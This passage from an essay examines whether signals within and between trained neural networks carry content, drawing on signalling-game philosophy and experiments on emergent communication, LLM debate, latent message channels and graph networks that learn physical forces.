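The distinction also applies to some of analysts' methods. Suppose an analyst trains a separate classifier to tell from a finished model's activations whether a sentence has a plural subject. The activations are cues for that classifier, because its success never affected them. Even a classifier that is always right wouldn't show that any part of the model uses the activations to convey whether the subject is plural.

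### Whether training is a selection process

Functional content requires a selection process, and networks learn mostly by gradient descent, which may not be one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a family of theories that base content on functions. In these theories, a thing's function is usually what it was selected for, by natural selection or a similar process. A commenter on the forum post *Optimisation selective versus predictive* doubts that gradient descent qualifies, because selective processes involve variation and selection. Evolution produces many different organisms and retains some of them, whereas gradient descent usually changes a single network and computes the direction of each change.

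Planer and Godfrey-Smith use a broader test: whether a process keeps successful dispositions and drops unsuccessful ones by trial and error "in a broad sense". They include reinforcement learning, which is how the agents in Foerster and colleagues' RIAL learn. A very small network illustrates gradient descent between a sender and a receiver.

Suppose the state $s$ is 1 or −1. The sender transmits $a s$, the receiver multiplies this by $b$, and the loss is the squared difference between the result and $s$. Because $s^2 = 1$, the loss is

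$$L = (1 - ab)^2$$

and the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -2b(1 - ab), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -2a(1 - ab)$$

The gradient for the sender's weight contains the receiver's weight, and vice versa. If both start at 0.5, each gradient is −0.75, and a step of size 0.1 raises both weights to 0.575. While the receiver ignores the message ($b = 0$), the gradient for $a$ is zero, so $a$ does not change. If both weights are zero, neither changes, which resembles the equilibrium in which the sexton and Revere do not communicate. The loss is zero whenever $ab = 1$, which includes $a = b = 1$ and the opposite code, $a = b = -1$. If something then pushes $a$ from 1 to 1.1 while $b$ is 1, the next step moves $a$ back towards 1.

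Each side therefore has its weight partly because of the other's, and training corrects small departures from a working code. That seems to be what functional content needs from selection, and it doesn't require a population of competing networks. A large network meets the equilibrium condition at best approximately. A Nash equilibrium has to withstand any change that one player makes alone, but a zero gradient only concerns very small changes. Engineers also often stop training while the loss is still falling slowly.

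In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, the philosopher Mallory applies a theory of this kind in detail to an algorithm that trains a network to learn a vector for each word from text. Mallory argues that these vectors describe facts about the contexts in which words appear and also direct how the system uses the vectors. On that view, the vector for "dog" is about how people use the word, not about the animals. This fits the definition of functional content, because the training loss for such an algorithm depends on texts.

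### Senders and receivers within one system

Two parts trained on a single loss have exactly the same interests. This doesn't rule out applying the Lewis game, which Lewis designed for players whose interests mostly agree. Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe a computer search of hundreds of thousands of three-state games, in which the degree of common interest predicted well whether informative signals could survive at equilibrium.

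The difficulty is identifying a sender and a receiver. Godfrey-Smith argues that this is also the main problem inside an organism. The senses and the muscles roughly fit these roles, but except in very simple cases, a network of processes lies between them, each using the activity of the ones before it. Planer and Godfrey-Smith add that the sender and receiver of a supposed signal are not simply everything upstream and downstream of it. Neurons also combine and transform activity as they pass it on, so the signal, its sender and its receiver are hard to separate.

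Memory is a controversial case. A diary clearly fits the model, since an earlier self writes it and a later self reads it. Many neuroscientists deny that memory in the brain works this way, but Randy Gallistel and Adam King argue that brains could not do what they do without a memory with addresses that they can write to and read from. Godfrey-Smith suggests the term "write-activate memory" for the mainstream view, in which experience leaves traces that usefully affect later behaviour without anything reading them.

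A similar question arises for the "reading" and "writing" that Elhage and colleagues describe in dense transformers. The residual stream does no processing of its own, so in one respect it fits the model better than a neuron does. But each attention head receives output from many components and sends its own to many others, and a defender of write-activate memory could reasonably describe its "reading" as activation.

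Planer and Godfrey-Smith hold that communication comes in degrees, with clear cases between organisms and marginal cases within them. They don't conclude that it is wrong to talk of communication in the marginal cases, but they warn that people are "enthusiastic sign-detectors" who tend to describe these cases in terms that only suit clear ones. On this scale, agents with private observations are close to the clear end, and two attention heads in a transformer are closer to the marginal end.

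### Content after training ends

Shea and colleagues' definition of functional content requires an equilibrium that a selection process maintains. Developers usually freeze a network's weights before people use it, and after that no selection process maintains the equilibrium. Taken literally, the definition would mean that a network loses all its functional content when training ends.

A historical reading avoids this result. Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe a view on which a sign's content is the condition under which past acts based on the sign succeeded and so kept it in use. On this reading, a frozen network keeps the content its training gave it. People usually think about animals this way. Natural selection doesn't change a vervet's inborn dispositions during its lifetime, yet few would deny that its calls have a function during that time.

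Suppose a sender emits a symbol for dogs and, by mistake, for some wolves, and the receiver's response succeeds only for dogs. During training, 95 out of 100 uses of the symbol are for dogs. After the weights are frozen, people use the system somewhere with many wolves, and only 20 out of 100 are for dogs. The informational content over dogs and wolves changes from ⟨0.95, 0.05⟩ to ⟨0.2, 0.8⟩. The functional content is still "dog", so most messages are now false. Whether the receiver responds to the symbol depends only on its present weights, so an experimenter can test this without knowing anything about the training.

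Philosophers use the example of Swampman, an exact copy of a person that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp, to discuss an odd consequence of the historical reading. Swampman behaves like the original, but his thoughts would have no content because he has no history of selection. Similarly, if a file of random numbers happened to match a trained network's weights, it would produce the same outputs, but the messages used to produce them would have no functional content. The forum discussion *Teleosemantics & Swampman* includes the view that a thing means what it was optimized to reflect, with gradient descent on a language model as an example. One reply there is that anyone who describes Swampman as if he had been optimized no longer bases content on actual history. The problem hardly arises for real networks, because they were actually trained and developers often have records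 of the training.

### Control without informative messages

Viera, in *Representation Without Informative Signalling*, objects that a system can represent something and use that representation to control other systems without sending them messages about it. Viera's example is the suprachiasmatic nucleus, a brain region that keeps a rhythm of about 24 hours in mammals. Animals lose most of their daily rhythms when it is damaged. In one study, chipmunks with such damage were active at night, and weasels killed them at a much higher rate than they killed other chipmunks.

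The nucleus as a whole keeps track of the time of day, but Viera argues that its outputs don't transmit it. The output that controls the hormone melatonin, for instance, is always the same mixture of chemicals and always starts the same response. If the seasons change or the animal migrates, the nucleus produces the same outputs at different times of day.

Viera compares this with two parents whose children can't keep track of time. One parent announces "It's 7:30!", and the children work out what they have to do. The other only says "School!" or "Soccer!" at the right moment. Both get the children to school on time, but the second never tells them what time it is. Viera concludes that representation is fundamentally about control, and that control needs informative messages only when the receiver must choose between several possible responses.

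A defender of the Lewis game can accept much of this. "School!" still has a meaning, though it works more like a command than a description. According to Planer and Godfrey-Smith, Lewis distinguished the two by which player has more discretion, and a signal is a command when the sender has more. Viera also considers whether the output for melatonin might mean "the conditions for sleep are satisfied". But the example does show that we can't infer the content of a message from the receiver's success. The children reliably arrive at 8:00, but nothing they hear is about the time. Similarly, a network component that does the right thing whenever a sentence is in French may merely have been switched on by another component that detected the French.

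### How to divide the world into states

Both kinds of content are lists with one entry per state, so someone has to decide what the states are. In *The Meaning of Biological Signals*, Artiga, Birch and Martínez call this the partition problem and attribute it to Artiga. In *Models, Information and Meaning*, Artiga argues that philosophers have learned a lot about content from signalling models, but that these models don't show that meaning is just a kind of information.

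In the game with three states and two messages, whether $M_1$ is ever false depends on how the states are counted. $M_1$ had the functional content "state 1" and was false in state 2. If states 1 and 2 are counted as a single state, act 1 has an average payoff of 5.5 in that state given $M_1$, which is above the baseline of 4. The functional content becomes "state 1 or 2", and $M_1$ is never false, although the players, rules and payoffs are the same. Shea and colleagues consider merging states in another game and have no settled view on when it's appropriate. They note that if states could be merged without restriction, every message that covers several states would become a perfect signal for one broader state.

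Whoever defines a formal game lists its states, but an analyst of a trained network has to choose them, and a poor choice can make a message seem to be about the wrong thing. Suppose a component sends one message when the subject of a sentence is far from the verb and another when it is near. The analyst collects sentences, half of them with plural subjects. The subject is far from the verb in 80% of the plural sentences and 20% of the singular ones. If the analyst's only states are "plural" and "singular", the message for "far" has the informational content ⟨0.8, 0.2⟩ and seems to be about number. If the states are "far" and "near", its content is ⟨1, 0⟩. In new sentences where number and distance are unrelated, its content for "plural" and "singular" becomes ⟨0.5, 0.5⟩, and the message no longer seems to be about number.

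Planer and Godfrey-Smith think a sign can be related to the world in several ways, so when accounts of content disagree, it's a mistake to look for the one relation that is the sign's meaning. They hold that once someone has described what the sender and receiver do, what this achieves and why they do it, there is nothing left to explain. For a trained network, this description would cover what makes the sending component's output vary, which of those variations the receiving component responds to, and how these responses affected the loss during training.

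## Messages between trained agents

Agents with a message channel are the easiest of the four systems to test because an experimenter can record every message and replace it with another. Whether the messages have to carry any information depends on what else the receiver can see.

### When a message has to carry information

In a referential game, a receiver uses the sender's symbol to pick out a target picture. If every round uses the same eight pictures, and each is equally likely to be the target, a receiver without a message is right one time in eight. If a trained pair is right 90% of the time, the receiver is getting information about the target, which can only come from the message.

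Call the target $T$, the message $M$ and the guess $G$. Since the guess depends on the target only through the message, the data-processing inequality applies:

$$I(T;G) \le I(T;M)$$

The receiver can lose information about the target but can't create any, so the message carries at least as much as the guess. Fano's inequality then limits how uncertain the target can still be, given the guess, if the receiver is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ and there are $n$ possible targets:

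$$H(T \mid G) \le h(\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \log_2(n-1), \qquad h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

The term $h(\varepsilon)$ is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The other term is the uncertainty about which of the remaining pictures is the target when it's wrong. For $n = 8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the sum is $0.47 + 0.1 \times 2.81 = 0.75$ bits. Eight equally likely targets have an entropy of 3 bits, so

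$$I(T;M) \ge 3 - 0.75 = 2.25 \text{ bits}$$

This bound is a minimum, and a real code may need more. Five symbols can carry up to 2.32 bits, which is enough to satisfy the bound but not to reach 90% accuracy. For each symbol, the receiver's best response is right for only one picture, so even seven symbols give at most 7/8, or 87.5%.

The argument requires that the receiver can learn about the target only through the symbol. If the pictures came in a fixed order with the target always first, the receiver could pick the first picture and ignore the symbol. The agents must also have solved the task. At chance accuracy, 12.5%, the bound is zero, so the channel between two untrained agents may carry nothing. As in the signalling games above, no target must be so common that a receiver could score well by always guessing it.

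When the conditions hold, a high score also shows positive listening, because a receiver that ignored the symbols would do no better than chance. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) therefore accept task success as an adequate measure of communication in referential games, where the agents only send and receive signals.

### What the agents communicate about

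Fano's bound gives the amount of information but doesn't specify what the information is about. The sender in the example could rank the pictures by brightness and use one symbol for each rank. The pair would score 100%, but no symbol would mean "dog", even if the brightest picture always happened to show a dog.

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, looked for this kind of mismatch in a game with two pictures. The pictures were photographs of 463 kinds of thing, such as beavers and bayonets, and the two in each round always showed different kinds. The agents saw each photograph only as a vector of 4,096 numbers, produced by a pretrained image-recognition network. The sender had 100 symbols. In one version, both agents saw the same two photographs. In the other, the receiver saw different photographs of the same two kinds, so the sender might have to name the kind of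 thing, such as a beaver, rather than just describe one photograph.

They then tested agents from each version on both versions and on pure noise, vectors of random numbers that depict nothing. Chance is 50%.

| | Tested on the same photographs | Tested on different photographs | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Trained on different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

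With two equally likely candidates, Fano's bound is $1 - h(\varepsilon)$ bits, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate and $h$ is the binary entropy function. At 95% accuracy, the messages carried at least 0.71 bits about which noise vector was the target, even though the vectors did not depict any object.

The noise result alone doesn't show that the agents ignored the objects in photographs. A sender that sorted every input into categories such as "dog" and "car" would also sort noise vectors into them, and a receiver with the same categories would often pick the right vector. The fall from 100% to 72% when agents trained on identical photographs were given different ones is better evidence, because a code for kinds of thing would have kept working.

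Bouchacourt and Baroni also compared how the agents represented the pictures. They computed the similarity of every pair of pictures in the sender's vectors, the receiver's vectors and the input vectors, then correlated the three sets of results. Among successful pairs of agents in the version with identical photographs, the correlation between sender and receiver was 0.98, but each agent's correlation with the input was 0.33. Two pictures of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the sender, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. Photographs of the same kind of thing became less alike on average, so the agents had not simply learned to ignore differences between one dog and another.

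Bouchacourt and Baroni's conclusion that the agents don't capture conceptual properties at all seems too strong for the version with different photographs. An accuracy of 83% requires at least 0.34 bits of information about something that photographs of the same kind tend to share. This shared property could be a colour or a texture rather than anything a person would call a concept, but it generalizes from one photograph to another.

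A further test used 1,000 pairs of noise vectors. When the experimenters made the other vector the target, the sender's most likely symbol changed for over 99% of the pairs. They take this as a sign that the sender compares the two inputs instead of describing the target on its own. The figure alone is weak evidence, since a sender that assigned 100 fixed labels evenly would also give different labels to 99% of random pairs. However, Bouchacourt and Baroni report the same patterns with as few as two symbols, and a sender with two fixed labels would give both vectors the same label in at least half the pairs.

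The functional content of such a symbol would be whatever difference between the inputs let the receiver choose correctly in training. An observer who listed the symbols next to the photographs could easily take them for nouns.

### Signals that the receiver ignores

Lowe and colleagues studied a case in which the receiver did not need the messages. In a matrix game, two agents each choose an action, and each agent has a table that gives its payoff for every combination of actions. Before they act, one agent, picked at random, sends a symbol and the other replies with one. Both agents see both symbols and both payoff tables, so a message can't reveal anything about the game itself, only what its sender is about to do.

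The experimenters drew new payoffs every round from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3, separately for each agent, so the agents' interests only partly agreed. The payoff tables had 2, 4 or 8 actions per agent, with 4, 6 or 10 symbols. The agents learned through REINFORCE, a method that makes a choice more likely when it earns a higher reward than expected. When the payoffs were the same in every round, no communication developed. Agents settled on one action or, in games of pure conflict, cycled between actions.

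Lowe and colleagues say that a sender shows positive signalling if its messages depend on its observations or its actions, and that a receiver shows positive listening if some message makes it behave differently than a message of all zeros would. They call these definitions very loose and use further measures to determine how strong each effect is.

Speaker consistency measures signalling. It's the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its own next action $a$, computed across many rounds:

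$$SC = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m)\,\ln\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

With natural logarithms and two equally common actions, the maximum is 0.69. With two symbols, the value would be roughly 0.2 if the symbol matched the action four times out of five.

Instantaneous coordination measures listening in the same way, by pairing one agent's message with the other agent's action, but it can miss real listening. Suppose agent 1 always announces its action truthfully and agent 2 always chooses the best reply. Because the payoffs are random, each reply is equally common after each announcement, so the measure is zero even though agent 2 relies on every message.

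Lowe and colleagues therefore propose the causal influence of communication, which they compute within one round at a time. They keep the receiver's observation $o$ fixed, feed in each possible message in turn, and record the receiver's action probabilities $\pi(a \mid o, m)$. For each round, the mutual information is

$$\sum_m p(m)\sum_a \pi(a \mid o,m)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid o,m)}{\sum_{m'}p(m')\,\pi(a \mid o,m')}$$

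and the measure is its average over rounds. Here $p(m)$ is the probability that the sender would send $m$ in that round. A sender that is certain to send one particular symbol therefore gets a value of zero, even if the receiver would respond to the others. This matters little in the smallest games, where the senders' choice of symbol stayed fairly random.

With random payoffs, the agents seemed to communicate. In the 2×2 games, speaker consistency was 0.202, compared with 0.001 for random messages, and a plot of one pair showed an agent clearly signalling its next action. Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents under changed conditions. In one condition, they scrambled the messages, so each agent received a random symbol instead of the one the other had sent.

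| Training | Speaker consistency, 2×2 | 4×4 | 8×8 | Mean reward, 2×2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 | 1.43 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 | 1.42 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 | 1.39 |
| Separate networks for message and action | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 | 1.41 |

Scrambling the messages made no detectable difference to the agents' reward or to how consistently their messages matched their actions. Since scrambling kept the original messages from ever reaching the receiver, usefulness to the receiver can't explain the match.

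The influence measure supports the same conclusion. It was within 2% of its minimum, the value it has when changing the message has no effect on the action, in 89.3% of 2×2 games, 97.9% of 4×4 games and 99.9% of 8×8 games. Lowe and colleagues report minimums of 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303, the natural logarithms of the numbers of messages (4, 6 and 10). Mutual information should have a minimum of zero, so these values include an offset. An offset of exactly this size would arise if the program averaged $p(a,m)$ over the messages instead of summing it. The offset is the same for all games of one size, so it doesn't affect the comparison, but it makes the raw numbers look like strong influence. Without it, the average for 2×2 games is 0.022, out of a possible 0.69.

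The signals came from the design of the sender's network, in which the same layers fed both the action output and the message output. Training shapes the last shared layer so that a linear function can separate situations that lead to action 1 from those that lead to action 2. The message output is another linear function of that layer, and almost any such function will differ somewhat between the two kinds of situation. Suppose one number in the shared layer is 1 before action 1 and −1 before action 2, and the message output's initial weights on that number are 0.5 for one symbol and −0.5 for the other. Softmax then gives the first symbol a 73% probability before action 1 and the second symbol a 73% probability before action 2, without any training of the message output.

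That fits the table, where an untrained message output gave nearly the default consistency. With separate networks, most of the effect disappeared. About a quarter of it remained in the 4×4 games, although Lowe and colleagues write that it disappears completely. In the biologists' terms from earlier, these messages are cues about the sender's action, because feedback from their use did not shape them.

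The receivers could still have used the cue. To find out why they didn't, Lowe and colleagues trained further networks to predict the opponent's action from a receiver's input, with and without the message. Leaving out the message barely reduced accuracy, since the payoff tables already allowed about the same prediction. The pattern also held with a different training method and agents that remembered the last five rounds. In that setup, speaker consistency in 2×2 games was 0.169 by default, 0.195 with scrambled messages and 0.016 with separate networks.

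### Why switching off a channel can mislead

An obvious test is to set all messages to zero after training and see whether the reward falls. Lowe and colleagues warn against it, because neural networks often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on. A small example shows how this can happen. The receiver gets a number $x$ and one of four symbols, coded as a list with a single 1, such as (0, 1, 0, 0). It computes

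$$x + m_1 + m_2 + m_3 + m_4 - 1$$

and performs action 1 if the result is positive. Every symbol adds exactly 1, so the result is always $x$ and the symbols make no difference to one another. If an experimenter sets the message to (0, 0, 0, 0), the result becomes $x - 1$, and the receiver acts wrongly whenever $x$ is between 0 and 1. The reward falls, although no message ever told this receiver anything.

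This receiver would even count as listening under Lowe and colleagues' formal definition, which compares a message with the zero vector. Comparing two messages that the sender could actually have sent avoids the problem. So does training a second pair of agents from scratch without a channel, which Lowe and colleagues recommend for measuring how much a channel adds to the reward.

If all the receiver's weights for the message inputs are zero, the messages can't affect its output, so no experiment is needed. Large weights don't prove that the messages affect the output, as the four weights of 1 in the example show. In the matrix games, the weights for messages were about as large as those for payoffs.

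### Rewarding agents for signalling and listening

Agents can also fail to use a channel that would help them. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why small improvements in signalling often don't move agents out of an equilibrium in which they don't communicate. Suppose one action is best 90% of the time, and a slightly informative symbol lowers the chance that it is best to 80%. The listener should still choose that action, so the speaker gains nothing by sending the symbol.

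They added terms to the training loss that reward each side separately. The speaker's term concerns the mutual information between its message $m$ and everything it has experienced so far, $x$:

$$I(m;x) = H(m) - H(m \mid x)$$

The term encourages the speaker to use all its symbols about equally often overall, which raises $H(m)$. It also steers $H(m \mid x)$, the randomness of the message in a given situation, towards about half its maximum. Directly maximizing the mutual information worked poorly. The suggested reason is that the gradients become infinite as the speaker's choices become fully determined.

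For the listener, a second function learns to predict its action probabilities with the messages blanked out. The listener gets a bonus for the difference between its actual probabilities and this prediction:

$$\sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid x) - \bar\pi(a \mid x')\big|$$

where $x'$ is the listener's experience without the messages.

In one of Eccles and colleagues' test tasks, the speaker sees a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols. The listener sees another digit and has to give the sum. Without a message, the listener can be right only about one time in ten, because it has no information about the speaker's digit. They report that the extra terms made this task easier to learn. In a larger task, a search for treasure on a grid, agents trained with these terms communicated more consistently and received more reward.

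Neither term directly rewards useful communication, and Eccles and colleagues note that most behaviour that maximizes them doesn't earn a high task reward. A speaker could earn the full signalling bonus by reporting how thick the pen strokes are, and a listener could earn its bonus by responding arbitrarily to every symbol, which usually does harm. The terms are meant to get agents to start using the channel, after which the task reward can shape the code. Because agents can score well without communicating usefully, high signalling and listening scores are poor evidence of successful communication in agents trained to maximize them.

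### Language models that read each other's text

Language models can exchange messages that people can read, but the models may not use them as a person would. In most experiments, every agent gets the whole question and could answer it alone, so the bottleneck argument doesn't apply, and a good team result doesn't show that the messages contributed to it.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of messages from the effect of having several agents. In a debate, agents answer a question, read other agents' answers, revise their own and then vote. The paper compared this with an immediate vote on the first answers, before any agent had read another's. Averaged over seven benchmarks, a single agent running the model Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.1%, five agents using the best form of debate scored 73.8%, and five agents voting immediately scored 76.9%. For Llama3.1-8B the figures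 were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Debate was slightly ahead on some benchmarks, but on arithmetic with Qwen, the immediate vote scored 99%, and three rounds of debate in which every agent read all the others' answers reduced this to 67%.

Most of the advantage over a single agent therefore came from voting. This doesn't mean the agents ignored one another, as a mathematical model in the same paper shows. In the model, an agent holds a count for each possible answer and adds one whenever another agent gives that answer. Suppose it has 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, a belief of 0.6 in the right answer, and hears from one agent with the same belief. With probability 0.6 the belief rises to 4/6, and with probability 0.4 it falls to 3/6. The average is still

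$$0.6 \times \tfrac{4}{6} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{3}{6} = 0.6$$

In one mathematical model of messages between agents, an agent's belief is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. Every message changes what the agent believes, but on average messages don't help. The model treats another agent's response only as a vote, so it leaves out any benefit from good arguments.

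*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures in more than 1,600 records of multi-agent systems into fourteen types. These types fall into three main groups, one of which is misalignment between agents. The systems' gains over single agents were often minimal. Cemri and colleagues observed the systems without changing any messages, so their study can't show which message caused which failure.

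In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the messages passed between models. One model drafted an answer, and a second model received the draft together with separate evidence, such as relevant passages or the layout of a database. The researchers hid the draft, showed it, or rewrote it to reach the opposite conclusion. They used five receiving models and five benchmarks.

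The receivers used the drafts, sometimes when they shouldn't have. They could answer 2,667 questions correctly from the evidence alone, but they got 297 (11%) of these wrong after seeing the draft. For one combination of model and benchmark, the share was 32%. In 77 of 82 such cases that Gong and colleagues examined, the receiver gave the same wrong answer as the draft. If the draft had only distracted the receivers, their wrong answers would have varied.

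When Gong and colleagues rewrote drafts to reverse the conclusion, accuracy moved in the expected direction in all 11 combinations they tested. The rewritten drafts changed more than the conclusion, so the researchers also tried changing only the final answer and one sentence. That had a significant effect in four of nine combinations, so the stated conclusion has some influence of its own, and the reasoning around it appears to add to that influence.

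They also ruled out a second attempt at the question as the cause of the errors. On database questions, gpt-4o-mini lost 17 correct answers when it saw the draft and 2 when it made the same number of attempts without one. Labelling the draft as unverified tool output made no detectable difference on the benchmark with enough data to tell, and telling the receiver to prioritize its evidence didn't reduce the errors.

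Strong effects like these can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions alone, then revise their answers after reading nothing, another agent's answer, or that agent's answer and full reasoning. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B on the questions in MedQA, a medical question set, that exactly one of the two agents initially answered correctly.

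| What the receiver reads | Wrong receiver becomes right | Right receiver becomes wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.9% | 1.7% | 5.2 points |
| Answer only | 38.8% | 19.8% | 19.0 points |
| Answer and reasoning | 80.2% | 57.8% | 22.4 points |

A receiver that always copied the sender would have 100% in both columns. Adding the reasoning made the receiver much more likely to copy the sender, but only slightly better at telling good advice from bad. Across all MedQA questions, Li and colleagues estimate an accuracy of 70.3% after a revision without a message and 70.9% after one with full reasoning. The small difference between these totals hides how much the messages affected the answers. On all four of their main benchmarks, full reasoning corrected more errors than the answer alone but also spoiled more correct answers.

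Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a message has to be about the question. In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, they had a helper model write background knowledge for a receiver without answering the question itself. The receivers' accuracy rose in all seven combinations of models and benchmarks, in one case from 617 to 645 correct answers out of 742.

Li and colleagues were mainly interested in a common argument for combining models, which relies on an imaginary oracle that picks a correct answer to each question if any of the methods found one. If the oracle does much better than the best single method, the methods seem to contribute different knowledge. But the oracle can also gain by chance. If two agents toss coins on yes–no questions, each is right half the time, and the oracle scores 75%. Li and colleagues therefore gave the receiver inputs that could not help it, either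 the same question with its options in a different order or a message written for another question. After they matched these inputs to the real messages in how often they changed the answer, the oracle's gain was a median of 76% of its gain with the real messages.

That figure covers text and hidden-state messages together. For text alone, real messages produced significantly larger gains than useless inputs in five of the seven combinations. That number fell to two when the matching also accounted for whether the receiver was initially right. The content of the text therefore seems to have mattered, but much of what looks like shared knowledge can arise because any extra input changes some answers.

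The same experiments suggest that receivers can do without many of the messages. In one setting, the system skipped the helper whenever the receiver was confident enough. It skipped 68% of the messages, and only 1.9% of the answers changed on the questions where it did so. Accuracy was still 3.24 points above the receiver's accuracy without messages, compared with 3.41 points when the receiver read every message.

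### When each agent has only part of the evidence

Experimenters can restore the bottleneck by dividing the evidence between agents. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If each reports only the probability that the two match, both say 50% whatever they have seen, and the messages carry no information about the answer. If both name their connector, the answer is certain. In a larger version of the task with 60 cases, combining correct probability reports gave the right answer in 44, because the reports, though readable and accurate, left out facts the decision needed. Passing on the facts gave the right answer in all 60.

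Chu and Shen also tested whether agents select the right facts. One agent had a table of yes–no entries and the other knew which entry mattered. If the agent with the table goes first, its message has to cover every entry, which takes about 64 bits for 64 random entries. If the other agent asks first, it needs 6 bits to identify the entry, and the reply needs 1 bit. With a limit of 64 tokens, two Qwen models answered all 100 questions correctly when one agent asked first, but only 74 when the agent with the table sent entries without knowing the question. When a more compact code let the whole table fit within the limit, asking first no longer helped. Gemma left out the query in 32 of 50 exchanges, although the task depended on it.

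A model can still make errors when it receives a complete message. Given a full table of 1,024 entries, Qwen 27B answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. When allowed more reasoning, it answered all 25 correctly. The message was the same both times, so the three errors came from how the model processed it.

### Swapping messages that people can't read

When language models exchange internal vectors instead of text, nobody can check by reading whether a message is relevant, so experiments often replace it with the message from another question. Zhang and Emu use this to split the effect of a message on accuracy into two parts:

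$$U_{\text{own}} - U_{\text{none}} = (U_{\text{other}} - U_{\text{none}}) + (U_{\text{own}} - U_{\text{other}})$$

Here $U$ is the accuracy with the message for the current question, with a message for another question, or with no message. On a set of school mathematics problems, messages changed the accuracy of Qwen3-4B by −1.0 points. This small net change combined a loss of 6.2 points from receiving any message with a gain of 5.2 points from receiving the right one. On harder problems, messages raised accuracy by 15.0 points, of which 8.3 also appeared with a message about another problem and 6.7 depended on the right content. The samples had only 100 and 60 problems, and both effects on school mathematics changed sign with a larger model.

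Zhang and Emu also had the receiver generate a message for itself with the same amount of computation. On the school problems, the sender's message did no better than the self-generated one. The receiver used content about the current question, but that content didn't have to come from another agent.

A wrong message can also be worse than none. *LatBridge* (2026) reports that replacing hidden-state messages with those from another problem of the same type reduced the mathematics accuracy of receivers from the Qwen family from 22.7% to 0.4%. The drop shows that these receivers depended heavily on the content of the messages. Measuring how much the correct messages helped requires a comparison with no message, which the paper notes can give different results from a mismatched message.

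In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026), each agent had one of the two facts needed to answer a science question. The agents were diffusion models, which revise a whole answer repeatedly instead of writing it token by token, and the message consisted of four vectors. Accuracy was 80.8% with the right message and 46.8% with one from another question. This 34-point difference is much larger than the 5 to 7 points that Zhang and Emu found for Qwen3-4B on mathematics. The two studies also used different models and tasks, but according to the bottleneck argument, the difference should be larger when the receiver can't get the missing fact any other way.

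## Messages in graph networks: forces, noise and unwanted neighbours

When agents can solve a task only by communicating, their score gives a minimum for how much information their messages carry, but not what the messages are about. In some graph networks, the task and the architecture together determine the content almost completely, and the clearest example comes from physics.

### Networks that learn forces

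Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, trained graph networks to predict the accelerations of simulated particles that push or pull on each other. Each simulation had four or eight particles in two or three dimensions. Every particle was a node with an edge to every other particle. One small neural network, the message function, computed the messages sent along the edges. Another, the update function, turned a particle's state and the sum of its incoming messages into an acceleration.

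Newtonian mechanics has the same layout. The forces on a particle add up to a net force, and dividing that by the particle's mass gives its acceleration. The messages could therefore be forces, but the loss only scored the accelerations, and the networks never received a force as a target. Cranmer and colleagues compared four training strategies:

- **Standard.** Each message has 100 numbers.
- **Bottleneck.** Each message has as many numbers as the space has dimensions, two or three.
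- **L1.** Each message has 100 numbers, and the loss includes a penalty on their average absolute size, which pushes unneeded numbers towards zero.
- **KL.** Each message has 100 numbers with random noise, and the loss includes a penalty that is lowest when a number is pure noise.

To test whether the messages were forces, they took the two or three message components that varied most and fitted each one as a weighted sum of the true force's components. The measure of fit, $R^2$, is 1 if the forces explain all the variation in the messages and 0 if they explain none.

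They also used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits the data. It tried to express the most variable message component in terms of the particles' masses, charges and positions. From the candidates, the researchers selected the formula that reduced the error most for the complexity it added. For a force proportional to $1/r$ in two dimensions, the bottleneck network's message came out as

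$$\frac{4.59\,m_2\,\Delta y - 15.5\,m_2\,\Delta x}{r^2}$$

where $m_2$ is the sending particle's mass, $r$ is the distance, and $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are its parts along each axis. This is a weighted sum of the two components of a $1/r$ force, since $\Delta x/r$ and $\Delta y/r$ only give the direction. A slightly simpler candidate, without $m_2$ in the first term, had an error of 2.48 instead of 0.47.

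The table gives $R^2$ for each simulation, with a tick where symbolic regression recovered the force law.

| Force | Dimensions | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges | 2 | 0.016 | 0.947 ✓ | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| Charges | 3 | 0.013 | 0.980 ✓ | 0.002 | 0.425 |
| $1/r$ | 2 | 0.000 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.796 ✓ |
| $1/r$ | 3 | 0.000 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.332 ✓ |
| $1/r^2$ | 2 | 0.004 | 0.993 ✓ | 0.990 ✓ | 0.770 |
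| $1/r^2$ | 3 | 0.002 | 0.994 ✓ | 0.977 ✓ | 0.214 |
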